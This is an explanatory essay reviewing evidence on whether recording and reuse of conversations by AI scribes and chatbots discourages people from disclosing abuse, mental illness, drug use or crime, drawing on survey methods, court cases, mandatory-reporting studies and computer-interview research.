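# Whether AI recording and reuse of conversations makes people disclose less about abuse, mental health and crime

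## What a chilling effect on disclosure is and how it is measured

A chilling effect is a fall in lawful speech or help-seeking caused by fear of the consequences of being observed or recorded. The phrase comes from American constitutional law. The US Supreme Court relied on the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to strike down overbroad anti-communist statutes, as Chen recounts in *Book review* (2026). Social scientists later applied it to the effects of surveillance on what people read, search for and write online. The same concern now arises in clinics where software records medical visits, and in conversations with chatbots. It matters most for sensitive disclosures, such as those about abuse, mental illness, drug use or crime, which could bring shame, harm or legal trouble if they spread.

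Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies…*, comment on an invented case in the AMA Journal of Ethics that illustrates how recording can keep a patient from disclosing drug use. The patient, XY, has a routine visit with a new doctor and wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms might explain some new symptoms. The clinic uses an ambient AI scribe, software that listens to the visit and drafts the clinician's note from the audio. XY does not want audio evidence of drug use to exist and declines on the consent form, which promises that refusing will not affect care. At the clinic, the medical assistant remarks that "most patients consent". The doctor explains that the tool now does the documentation and asks whether something specific is worrying XY. XY feels awkward and agrees to the recording, but later answers "No"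 when the doctor asks about any further questions.

The case is fictional, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. But a patient with nothing to ask would also have said "No," and most of the difficulty in this field comes from telling such patients apart from those who, like XY, hold back a question.

### A comparison with what the person would have said

A person's silence is a chilling effect only if they would have spoken without the recorder. People also leave things out of a medical visit because they forget, run out of time or would be embarrassed in front of any doctor. In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship, Surveillance and New Technology*, Jonathon Penney, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Hendrix (2026) that researchers once had to establish a counterfactual, meaning how a person would have spoken or acted without the threat,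 for instance by survey.

The baseline for that comparison is far from full disclosure. In *PolDrugs 2025*, a Polish survey on psychoactive substances, only 40% of respondents with a history of psychiatric treatment said they would tell the doctor the truth about their drug use whatever the circumstances. If a clinic found that 60% of its patients were not fully open about drugs with a scribe present, it would need the same figure for visits without one to judge whether the scribe had any effect.

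Lawful communication can include talk about illegal activity, such as asking a doctor about psychedelic mushrooms, which are illegal to possess in many places. Withholding a lawful disclosure is not necessarily a mistake. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, want future research to separate chilling effects from protective restraint, a considered response to a real risk. The two may be impossible to distinguish when disclosures are sensitive. For example, a parent in a custody dispute who does not mention drug use because the conversation is recorded may be reasoning well and getting worse care as a result.

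People hold back in several ways, and most studies can detect only some of them. XY went silent. Another patient might cancel the visit or never open a chatbot account, and so be missing from any study that examines conversations. Someone else might mention "trouble at home" instead of violence, which a researcher who codes transcripts for whether a topic came up would count as disclosure. Some people disclose elsewhere, to a friend, on an anonymous forum, or to the same doctor once the recorder is off. In that last case, a transcript would show a loss even though the information reached the person who needed it. Festic and colleagues heard in focus groups that the effect is sometimes only a second thought or a slight rewording, which is hard to measure. They also found a few people who became more comfortable after reminders of surveillance, perhaps out of defiance.

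### What people may be afraid of

In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that sensitivity bias arises in surveys only when four conditions hold. The respondent must have someone in mind who might learn the answer, believe that this person can learn it at least roughly, have an idea of which answer that person would prefer, and expect negative consequences for giving a different one. These conditions also apply fairly well to a clinic or a chat window.

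Recording and reuse can discourage disclosure in several ways. The presence of a recorder can make people guarded even if nobody will ever play the audio. Researchers call this reactivity, a change in behaviour that comes from knowing about observation or recording. A patient may also trust the doctor but not want an insurer, a spouse with the portal password or a software contractor to see the words. If the recording is kept permanently, people not yet in the patient's life, such as a future employer, might gain access to it. Some patients may fear specific legal consequences, such as a prosecution, a custody ruling or a record in an immigration file. The consequences of training reuse, the use of a person's conversations to train or improve an AI model, are less definite, because nobody can tell the person which later system will have learned from the words or whether any of them could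 resurface. A survey that asks about "AI recording" in general does not separate these concerns. This is a practical problem because a clinic that deletes its audio after a week has addressed only permanence, at best, and possibly nothing the patient cared about.

Researchers also disagree about how deliberate the response is. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) models it as a judgement about consequences. In this model, people who feel more watched think bad outcomes are more likely, so they view communicating less favourably and intend to do it less. Penney doubts that calculation explains most of the evidence. He argues that people also conform under observation without noticing, and he names four things that strengthen the response: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the person in particular, and the power of whoever is watching. Telling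 people accurately who can see the recording ought to restore some candour if they are weighing risks, but a better consent form may do little if much of the response is unconscious.

Fear of judgement and fear of a lasting record usually both discourage disclosure, but talking to a machine can reduce the first while increasing the second. Blair and colleagues separate these fears as worry about what is socially desirable and worry about what is safe. A chatbot has no facial reactions, so people may feel less shame and say more, which is also the usual explanation for candour in older computer interviews. But its provider may keep every word, whereas a human listener would forget most of them. The net effect could be more disclosure or less, and it could differ by topic. Shame may matter most for sexual problems, and the record for crime. An ambient scribe is worse for disclosure because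 it adds a record while the doctor is still in the room to judge.

### What happens to the words

An AI scribe records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. In early versions, according to Gerke and Simon, the recording, transcript and note typically went first to an outside company, whose staff read them; newer versions skip that step. Gulf Today's *At some doctors offices AI is listening in exam room* (2025) lists the recording, the transcription summary and the doctor's final version as separate records, and mentions domestic violence as a subject that patients may want kept out of all three.

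An AI scribe leaves some of the conversation out of its note. Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia, tells patients in its *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)* that the tool filters out small talk, that the care team approves every note, and that patients can stop the recording at any time. Kirsten Ostherr and her co-authors, whose article in The Lancet is the subject of Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record*, are more wary of the filtering and describe scribes as technologies that select and reshape patients' stories. If a patient in XY's position mentions mushrooms, the remark may be left out of the note but remain in the audio, or it may appear in the note in words the patient would not have chosen.

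People usually type to a chatbot, and their text goes to the provider's servers. Three things may then happen to it, which users easily confuse. The provider may store the text, often as part of the account's history. Staff or contractors may read some of it, for instance to investigate misuse or grade the quality of answers. The provider may also use it to train a later model. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings and does not store the conversation for anyone to look up, although models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Opting out of training does not necessarily stop storage or human review.

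### Confidentiality, privilege and mandatory reporting

Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on what somebody said in private. The main federal source of that duty in American health care is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds clinicians, hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. Gerke and Simon think that a scribe's vendor would probably fall under it. They also point out that patients can sign away protection without understanding what they have authorised, and that HIPAA does not cover data from which a hospital has removed names and other identifiers, even though others can often work out whose data they are. Wiretapping law provides some of the missing protection. In *US v Hollern*, a chiropractor's patients had agreed to be recorded for medical purposes. He reused the recordings, without their consent, to coach other chiropractors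 in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him.

Privilege is narrower than confidentiality. It is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of court evidence, such as those between client and lawyer or, in the United States, patient and psychotherapist. Much confidential material isn't privileged, and a court can usually order whoever holds it to produce it. Mandatory reporting requires certain people, commonly doctors, teachers and therapists, to tell the authorities about particular disclosures, above all child abuse. A parent who keeps quiet because of this duty would do so even without a recorder, so the effect of the duty belongs in the baseline, while a recording adds proof of what the parent said.

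### Four ways of studying the effect

The cheapest study design is to ask people a hypothetical question, such as whether they would tell their doctor about drug use if software were recording. The answers measure stated withholding, which is what people say they would keep back. They can cover situations that hardly anyone has met yet, and they show which topics worry people. But they are weak predictors of what people will do. XY, for example, stated a firm refusal but dropped it when the doctor asked a question.

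Questions about past behaviour at least concern something that happened. Büchi and colleagues surveyed 1,202 Swiss internet users in 2018 and 2019. About 20% agreed that they did not look up certain topics online because the data traces could harm them, and 45% agreed that, for this reason, they did not always share their opinions. This wording relies on respondents to judge why they held back. Büchi and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately, because a neutral question would have made slight self-restraint hard to distinguish from ordinary reasons such as lack of interest.

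A randomised experiment can measure a chilling effect without relying on respondents to identify its cause. Festic and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, there was a 70% chance, decided at random, that both would mention data surveillance. For example, one control article reported new abortion bans in US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how others might use the data under such a ban. Participants' comfort with sharing an opinion was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale after the surveillance versions than after the control versions. Participants could also decline a personal question by ticking that they were not comfortable answering online, and the odds that they answered were about 23% lower after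 the surveillance versions.

That last figure comes close to observed withholding, which is the measured difference in disclosure with and without the recording or reuse. But the manipulation was weak. It raised the average sense of surveillance only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of five, so the control group also felt watched. Participants also said that they trusted the university and held back more in daily life. Such an experiment can establish a cause, but no ethics board will let researchers randomly assign people to a real risk of prosecution.

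Before-and-after comparisons study how people behave when the risk is real. They look for an abrupt change in behaviour around an event that researchers didn't stage, as Penney did with Wikipedia traffic around the surveillance revelations of 2013. The samples can be very large, but anything else that changed at the same time could also explain the result. When a clinic introduces an AI scribe, for example, the note-taker changes along with the patient's situation. Mentions of drug use in the notes could rise because the software writes more down, even while patients say less.

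### Counting what nobody said

In all four designs, as with XY's "No", a denial may hide the behaviour being studied. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013) express this algebraically in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*. If μ is the share of people who engage in a behaviour and p is the share of those people who admit it when asked, the survey measures only the product, μp. For example, if 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients use drugs and half of them admit it, the clinic records 100 yeses and 900 noes, and 100 of the noes (11%) come from users. It would record the same 100 yeses if only 100 patients used drugs and all of them admitted it.

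Researchers can sometimes check what people disclose against outside evidence. Blair and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use. No comparable test exists for partner violence or suicidal thoughts, and official records are no substitute. According to *Measurement innovation for sensitive behaviours*, police and clinic records undercount partner violence because so many survivors never report it.

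The list experiment avoids this problem by making each answer anonymous. Researchers randomly split the sample in half. One half hears, say, four ordinary statements and reports only how many are true; the other half hears the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, the difference of 0.2 means that the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of people, though no one has revealed whether it applies to them. If only 10% admit it when asked directly, that suggests half of the people it applies to withheld it. Aronow and colleagues combine the two methods by applying the list only to people who answered no to the direct question. In this example, 10% said yes and the difference in averages among the other 90% is 0.11, so the estimate is 10% + (90% × 0.11), which is again about 20% but with less statistical noise.

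The method works only if people count honestly when their individual answers are hidden, and respond to the ordinary statements in the same way in both halves of the sample. A count of five reveals the sensitive answer, because it means that all five statements apply. Bogler, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing sensitivity bias in survey questions on sexual behaviour…*, therefore chose ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person. Among 2,270 adults in Dar es Salaam, they found misreporting on injected drugs and partner violence but none on alcohol, so researchers should test whether a topic is sensitive before treating it as such.

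The bigger weakness is imprecision. In the example above, with 500 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one item, the 95% confidence interval around 20% runs from roughly 8% to 32%. It includes the 10% from the direct question, so the survey could not show that anyone had withheld anything. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Schaub, Greiner-Filsinger and colleagues, 2025) had the same problem. It got 1.6% from a direct question about personal experience and 2.4% from a list, with an interval from −5.4% to 10.2% around the list estimate. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives corrected figures for when a list experiment has a lower overall error than a direct question. With 1,000 people, misreporting must exceed 5.6 percentage points, and with 2,000 it must exceed 3.9. Blair and colleagues found that misreporting is usually below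 10 points. Even a few points can be a large share of the people concerned, and in the example, 10 points were half of all users.

A list experiment on its own measures withholding from all causes combined. To isolate the effect of recording, researchers can assign recording at random and ask everyone directly. Both groups then contain about the same share of users, so any difference in how many people say yes reflects candour, provided that nobody confesses falsely or declines to take part. If 14% say yes without a recorder and 10% say yes with one, recording has stopped 4% of people from saying yes, which is a fifth of the users in the example. Researchers can calculate the 4% without knowing how many users there are.

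Anonymous methods can help separate the effect of the listener from the effect of the record. In a 2022 survey of 6,256 women in Nigeria, *Are self-reported fertility preferences biased* compared direct answers about wanting to avoid pregnancy with answers given under two kinds of concealment. Hiding the answer from the interviewer, while researchers could still link it to the woman, made little difference (62.9% against 64.0%). When nobody could link the answer to her, the share fell from 65.2% to 48.9% on one list and 56.9% on another. This fits the idea that later access to an answer can matter more than the interviewer's presence, at least for this question in this place. However, the results from the two lists differ by eight points, which is as large as many of the effects researchers want to detect.

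## Confidentiality warnings in therapy and research from 1976

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his therapist that he would kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. According to her parents' lawsuit, the therapist asked the campus police to detain him for psychiatric observation. They held Poddar briefly, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the intended victim, call the police or take some other step. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or if a competent therapist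 would have.

From 1976 on, a therapist in California might pass on what a patient said about violence. AI recording and reuse of conversations create the same problem, since the words may reach other people. Researchers have tried for several decades to find out whether this possibility makes therapy patients say less.

### A prediction without much data behind it

The university's lawyers and the American Psychiatric Association told the court that a duty to warn would keep violence-prone people out of therapy and hamper the treatment of others. The majority replied in a footnote that lawyers had made a similar prediction in a 1970 case about compelled testimony, yet psychotherapy in California did not seem to have suffered. It called the new prediction "equally dubious". Justice Clark, dissenting, thought the harm was certain. He expected some people to avoid treatment and others to attend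 but say less. He argued that therapy would then fail patients it could have kept from violence, so the duty would cause a net increase in violence.

Clark's only figure on disclosure came from a 1962 survey, in which five of every seven people said they would be less likely to tell a psychiatrist everything without an assurance of confidentiality. Appelbaum, Kapen and colleagues appear to discuss the same survey in *Confidentiality* (1984). They describe it as a law student's poll of 108 "idiosyncratically selected" people and put the share at 42%. Both figures may be right, because 45 people are 42% of 108 and five sevenths of 63. The higher figure may leave out everyone who gave no clear answer.

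Twenty years after *Tarasoff*, in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the psychiatrists' view that patients say less when therapy may not stay confidential. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, had shot and killed a man on duty and then attended about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The man's family wanted the social worker's notes for their lawsuit. By seven votes to two, the justices recognised a privilege for such conversations in the federal courts. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the mere possibility of disclosure may impede therapy, and that without a privilege these conversations "would surely be chilled". He added that courts lose little evidence by protecting therapy, because patients would not make damaging admissions without that protection. Supporters of a privilege for chatbot conversations now use much the same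 argument.

Stevens also refused to let trial judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case, because patients would then be unable to predict what would stay private. But in a footnote he left room for an exception when a therapist's disclosure is the only way to avert a serious threat of harm.

Justice Scalia asked in dissent how likely it was that fear of litigation kept anyone from therapy or from speaking candidly there, and how much a privilege with exceptions would reduce that fear. He pointed out that psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed. In the early 1980s the United Kingdom and the common-law provinces of Canada had no doctor-patient privilege either, and people there still went to therapists. This is a fair reply to the claim that therapy would collapse without a privilege, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that patients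 would disclose less, because a patient can attend every week and leave out the affair, the drinking or the shooting. Nobody outside the room knows whether Redmond left anything out of her own 50 sessions, which Illinois law protected but which took place while federal appeals courts disagreed about the privilege.

Stevens's claim is best treated as a two-part hypothesis that weaker confidentiality leads fewer people to seek therapy and leads those who do to say less.

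### What patients said they feared

Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 58 outpatients at a psychiatric clinic in Pittsburgh, most of whom had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a mood disorder. Of the 54 who answered the question, 57% said it would harm the relationship if a therapist revealed information without permission. But only 10% had ever worried that their own therapist might do so.

The patients' objections depended heavily on who would find out. 5% reacted negatively to the idea of an unauthorised disclosure to another therapist for consultation, compared with 33% for disclosure to insurers, 39% to family members, 43% to courts and 76% to employers. The patients also reacted more strongly to the release of written records than to what a therapist might say aloud, which is a reason to expect a recording would bother them more than a spoken disclosure.

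Earlier surveys that Appelbaum and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. In one, 22% of 76 psychotherapy patients said that fear of disclosure had at some point held them back from seeking therapy. In another, by Shuman and Weiner, only 8% of 79 psychiatric patients said that knowing of a law against disclosure would have brought them to treatment sooner, and 96% relied on psychiatrists' professional ethics to protect them. Shuman and Weiner also questioned 121 adult-education students, who would not have considered confidentiality when deciding what to tell a therapist unless someone warned them that it might be absent. After a warning, they expected to say much less about sensitive subjects.

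The review's one piece of evidence about behaviour concerns consent rather than candour. Staff at a community mental health centre simply asked some patients to release information to state agencies, and all of them agreed. When staff explicitly told 363 patients that they could refuse, 65% refused. Agreement to a routine request was therefore a poor guide to what these patients wanted, much as it was for XY, the fictional patient who agreed to the scribe. This does not show that the patients who agreed went on to say less in therapy. If anything, Appelbaum and colleagues took the episode as a sign that a mild threat to privacy would not drive people out of care.

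### Experiments that changed the warning

Woods and McNamara (1980), in *Confidentiality*, gave undergraduates a standard interview with questions of varying intimacy. They randomly assigned the students to three groups: one was promised confidentiality, one was told that their answers would not be confidential, and one was given no particular expectation. Students who were promised confidentiality were more open than those told that their answers were not confidential. The study observed withholding directly, but the students were volunteers with little to lose, and hardly any clinic tells its patients outright that nothing they say is confidential.

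A master's thesis, *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure* (1981), applied a similar design to early adolescents. What they heard about confidentiality influenced their behaviour, though perhaps differently for boys and girls. Most of them assumed that the conversation was confidential unless the interviewer explicitly told them otherwise. Shuman and Weiner's findings on students suggest that adults assume the same. If so, a "neutral" control group behaves like a group promised confidentiality, and a warning removes an assumption people already held but may have no effect if nobody reads it.

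Therapists cannot honestly promise complete confidentiality, so it is more useful to compare absolute with limited protection. Nowell and Spruill (1993) did this in *If It's Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed?* Participants said they were more willing to disclose when told that confidentiality was absolute than when told that it had limits. *Confidentiality of Mental Health Information*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1999 report on mental health, makes clear that this finding is about stated willingness.

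The same chapter identifies Taube and Elwork's *Researching the Effects of Confidentiality Law on Patients' Self-Disclosures* (1990) as one of the few experiments on patients in treatment. How much these patients disclosed depended largely on how well they understood confidentiality law and how much its exceptions mattered in their own circumstances. For example, a rule about reporting child abuse gives a childless patient with insomnia no reason to hold back, but it may affect whether a parent who has hit a child brings up the subject.

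This also helps explain why some experiments found no effect. Roback and Shelton, whose 1995 review the chapter cites, noted that in several studies the limits on confidentiality did not deter disclosure. But people who thought they risked serious legal or social consequences did disclose less once they knew that certain admissions had to be reported. An average over all patients can miss this. Suppose that 5% of patients have something reportable to disclose and that a warning stops half of them from disclosing it. The share who disclose it falls from 5% to 2.5%, and a researcher would need roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. An experiment with a few dozen students would almost certainly report no effect.

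Kremer and Gesten (1998), in *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients’ Willingness to Self-Disclose*, studied whether people tell a therapist less when an insurer may see the information. Managed care is a form of American health insurance in which the insurer reviews ongoing treatment and may ask the therapist for the patient's history, symptoms and progress before paying for more sessions. Kremer and Gesten gave therapy clients and potential clients descriptions of the standard limits on confidentiality, a rationale for accepting limits, or what managed care typically requires. Clients and potential clients were both less willing to disclose under managed care than under the standard limits. Those who heard that an insurer might need treatment information were also less willing to seek therapy, according to *Literature Review of Privacy Issues in Managed Care*, part of a report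 for the US health department.

Of the therapy experiments, Kremer and Gesten's comes closest to the situation with AI. *Tarasoff* warnings concern rare emergencies, whereas managed care routinely sends information about ordinary patients to an outside company. In one study that the literature review cites, all eight managed-care organisations reserved the right to see any member's full record, including psychotherapy notes. However, Kremer and Gesten measured only what people said they were willing to do.

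### Adolescents and their parents

Teenagers usually fear that a parent will find out what they disclose. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 Massachusetts high-school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out.

In a randomised trial, *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (Ford, Millstein and colleagues, 1997), 562 Californian high-school students listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in a third. About 47% of the students who heard either promise said they would be willing to tell that doctor sensitive information about sex, drugs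 and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. Hearing a promise also raised the share willing to see the doctor again from 53% to 67%. Fewer students would return to the doctor who mentioned exceptions (62%) than to the one who promised complete confidentiality (72%).

Even with a promise of confidentiality, more than half of the students were unwilling to disclose. The promise made a difference, but more of them held back for other reasons, probably embarrassment in many cases. The students only imagined themselves as patients, so the trial measured what they said they would withhold.

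For *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*, Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell parents that their daughters were seeking prescription contraceptives, 59% of the girls said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Almost none said they would stop having sex. The girls knew the clinics and had a personal stake in the decision. But many would have opposed such a law, which gave them a reason to answer strongly, and the survey missed girls who already stayed away because they assumed the clinic would tell their parents.

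### When states changed their reporting laws

When legislatures widen a duty to report, they expose some patients to a real risk of prosecution. In *Effects of Statutes Requiring Psychiatrists to Report Suspected Sexual Abuse of Children*, Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) studied one such change among patients at the Johns Hopkins clinic for sexual disorders in Baltimore. In 1988 Maryland began to require clinicians to report child sexual abuse that patients disclosed they had committed during treatment, and in 1989 it extended the duty to abuse committed before treatment.

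Patients disclosed abuse during treatment about 21 times a year before the first change, and not at all afterwards. Self-referrals by abusers whom the authorities had not yet detected fell from about seven a year to zero after the second change. The new duties did not increase the number of abused children whom the clinic identified, and clinicians could no longer use patients' disclosures to intervene on a child's behalf.

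Chance is not a plausible explanation. If self-referrals arrive at random and average seven a year, a year without any should happen about once in 1,100 years, and a fall from 21 disclosures to none is far less likely. The cause is harder to establish, because this was one clinic with no comparison state, its own staff did the counting, and defence lawyers may have told clients to stay away or keep quiet. The lack of disclosures also doesn't show how much abuse went on unreported. Still, this is about as direct a measure of withholding as this literature has. These patients had an extreme amount to lose, so it would be a mistake to generalise from them to, for example, a patient who drinks too much.

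In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards tested Justice Clark's prediction about violence. States adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, so he compared changes in homicide rates in states that adopted them with changes elsewhere. He estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5%. At the 1980s level of about 20,000 homicides a year in the United States, that would be around 1,000 additional deaths annually if every state had such a law. This seems too many, because only people who were in therapy, or would otherwise have entered it, could respond to the law, and few of them would have gone on to kill. States also did not adopt the laws at random, and homicide rose and fell sharply over these decades for reasons that differed from state to state, including the crack trade. Even if the estimate is right, patients' silence need not be the cause, since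 therapists might also have turned away patients who seemed violent. The study therefore gives some support to Clark's prediction but is weak evidence about disclosure.

Victims worry about losing control over what happens after they disclose. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed 2,462 survivors who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had at some time not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report the abuse. Among survivors whose disclosure had led to a report, most said the report had made their situation worse. The survivors were describing real decisions, but the survey relies on their own explanations of the cause. The sample probably leans towards bad outcomes, because someone whose doctor's report ended the violence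 has less reason to call a hotline. It also misses anyone whom the laws frightened away from every source of help.

Supporters of reporting laws can accept all of this. A majority of the judges in *Tarasoff* accepted that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings, but considered this reasonable because warnings might save lives. Many of the people whom these laws protect cannot seek help for themselves. A doctor can find a toddler's old fractures on an X-ray, so a duty to report them doesn't make the child disclose less, though it might lead a parent to avoid the hospital. Professionals, most of whom have a duty to report, make about two thirds of the reports to American child-protection agencies.

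A reporting law does more good than harm roughly when (1 − *d*) × *r* is greater than *t*, where *d* is the share of disclosures the law deters, *r* is the chance that a report prevents further harm, and *t* is the chance that treatment or informal intervention would have prevented it without a report. This assumes that patients who stay silent get no protection. With invented figures of 60% for *r* and 30% for *t*, the law breaks even when it deters half of all disclosures. On Berlin, Malin and Dean's numbers, *d* was close to 100%, so no value of *r* could justify the law at that clinic. When the evidence is a fracture instead of a confession, *d* may be near zero, and the duty to report looks much better. The question is therefore mostly empirical, but *d* presumably differs between offenders, victims and frightened parents, and nobody has good estimates for most of these groups.

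A law's deterrent effect also depends on whether clients hear about it before they disclose. A survey of 428 American mental health professionals found that 37% warned all clients about the duty to report child abuse. Another 36% raised it only once they suspected abuse, and 21% only after the client had disclosed it. Late warnings preserve disclosure because clients don't know the consequences when they speak. This may protect some children, but it would be an uncomfortable basis for a consent policy.

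### Promises to survey respondents

Survey researchers, by contrast, can usually promise real confidentiality, and they want to know whether the promise improves responses. *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the results of 30 experimental studies. After an assurance, people responded somewhat more often or more fully to sensitive questions, but the average effect was small. Assurances made no reliable difference when the questions were innocuous.

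The small average effect of promising confidentiality in surveys is compatible with the therapy evidence. Most respondents have no particular reason to fear exposure, and some don't believe the promise. As with the therapy patients, the effect should be concentrated among the few people with a reason to care. Researchers also can't assume that respondents are candid just because a survey promises confidentiality, which is one reason they use list experiments.

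Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (1992) that people who read an elaborate assurance of confidentiality expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part than people who read a brief one or none. These readers seem to have taken the length of the assurance as a sign that the questions would be sensitive. A long list of safeguards on a consent form for an AI scribe might alarm patients in the same way, especially those who had assumed, like the adolescents in the 1981 study, that the conversation was private.

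In an experiment on warnings, participants who say less after reading three paragraphs about data protection may be reacting to the risks described there, or only to the reminder that risks exist. Comparing a promise of confidentiality with a warning cannot separate these explanations. The experiment also needs a group that reads a notice of the same length with no added risk in it.

### The Boston College tapes

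Between 2001 and 2006 the Belfast Project, an oral history based at Boston College, recorded former paramilitaries from both sides of the Northern Ireland conflict. The interviewers came from the same communities. Participants signed agreements that gave them control over the release of their interviews until they died, and on that understanding some talked about bombings, kidnappings and killings. The college's agreement with the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, limited this promise to what American law allowed, but the interviewees' agreements did not include that limit.

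In 2011 the US government subpoenaed interviews on behalf of the police in Northern Ireland, who were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, whom the IRA had abducted in 1972. Moloney and one of the interviewers, Anthony McIntyre, fought the subpoenas and lost. A federal appeals court held that a promise of confidentiality to research participants did not outweigh a criminal investigation. The college appealed separately, and the court cut the number of interviews to be handed over from 85 to 11. The police received those 11. The college later offered to return recordings to participants who wanted them.

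The project is hard to use as a measure of how the promise of confidentiality affected disclosure, because nobody interviewed a similar group without it. But it is difficult to believe that these men and women would have described unsolved murders on tape if they had expected the police to listen. They were persuaded to talk by a mistaken belief about who would hear the recordings. A study that compares people with and without a promise can detect the effect of such a belief, but it can't show whether a court will respect the promise if somebody seeks the tape ten years later.

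The tapes also raise doubt about whether confidentiality makes people more truthful. Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell, a former IRA leader, over McConville's murder, relying on an interview that they said was his. In 2019 the judge excluded it as unreliable and the jury cleared him. The judge observed that the promise to keep the interview secret during the speaker's lifetime might have freed him to tell the truth, but might equally have freed him to lie, exaggerate and blame other people. Most of the experiments in therapy and survey research measure how much people disclose, or how willing they say they are to disclose, and assume that more disclosure is more accurate.

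## Computer interviews and recorded consultations before AI

The therapy experiments varied what people were told about confidentiality, whereas survey researchers replaced the human interviewer with a computer. People often disclosed more to the computer, even though it kept an exact record of every answer, so recording does not always make people guarded.

### How a computer interview works

In an audio computer-assisted self-interview, each question appears on a laptop screen while a recorded voice reads it aloud through headphones, and the respondent presses a key to answer. The software automatically skips questions that don't apply, such as further questions about cocaine for someone who has never used it. In *Exploring racial/ethnic differences in substance use*, researchers used this method with teenagers in the juvenile justice system because many high-risk teenagers struggle with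 reading and with instructions to skip questions. A research assistant stayed in the room to help, but no justice staff were present.

In *Science* in 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues cited an estimate that women's answers in face-to-face interviews accounted for only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States. Such underreporting gave researchers good reason to look for an alternative to interviewers. Turner and Ku's team ran their experiment as part of a 1995 national survey of 1,690 males aged 15 to 19. They randomly assigned about 80% of them to answer by computer and the rest to answer the same questions on paper.

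Portner (1998), in *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior*, writes that 5.5% of the boys who answered by computer reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% of those who answered on paper. For crack cocaine use in the past year the figures were 6% and 3.3%, and for carrying a gun in the past month, 12% and 8%. The two groups gave similar answers about less stigmatised behaviour, so the computer didn't simply make people say yes more often. The largest ratios are imprecise, because 1.5% of the paper group is only about five boys. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Are Teen Males Sexually Riskier Than We Thought?* (1998), computer users were 14 times as likely to report sex with someone who injected drugs, a ratio that must also depend on very few boys in the paper group.

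Neither group gave its answers to an interviewer, so embarrassment in front of one cannot explain the difference. Laura Lindberg, one of the researchers, suggested that the boys disclosed more on the computer because they thought other people were less likely to read answers stored on its drive than answers on paper. People who have since received letters about data breaches may not share that belief. Some boys may also have had trouble reading the paper form.

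A computer can also be less private than paper, because people nearby can read a screen more easily than a sheet covered by an arm. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota, answered questions about drugs, crime, self-harm and abuse in 1996. On most of these topics, those using paper reported more than those using computers, and the computer users sitting closest to other pupils reported the least.

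### Whether the advantage lasted

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. On average, people disclosed 0.33 standard deviations more on a computer than by other methods, or 0.21 without six outlying studies. The difference was 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews, which means that the average person at a computer disclosed more than roughly 73% of those interviewed. It was only 0.20 compared with paper, which suggests that most of the advantage over an interview comes from having no interviewer. The advantage was larger for sensitive questions than for others (0.35 against 0.16), and among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults.

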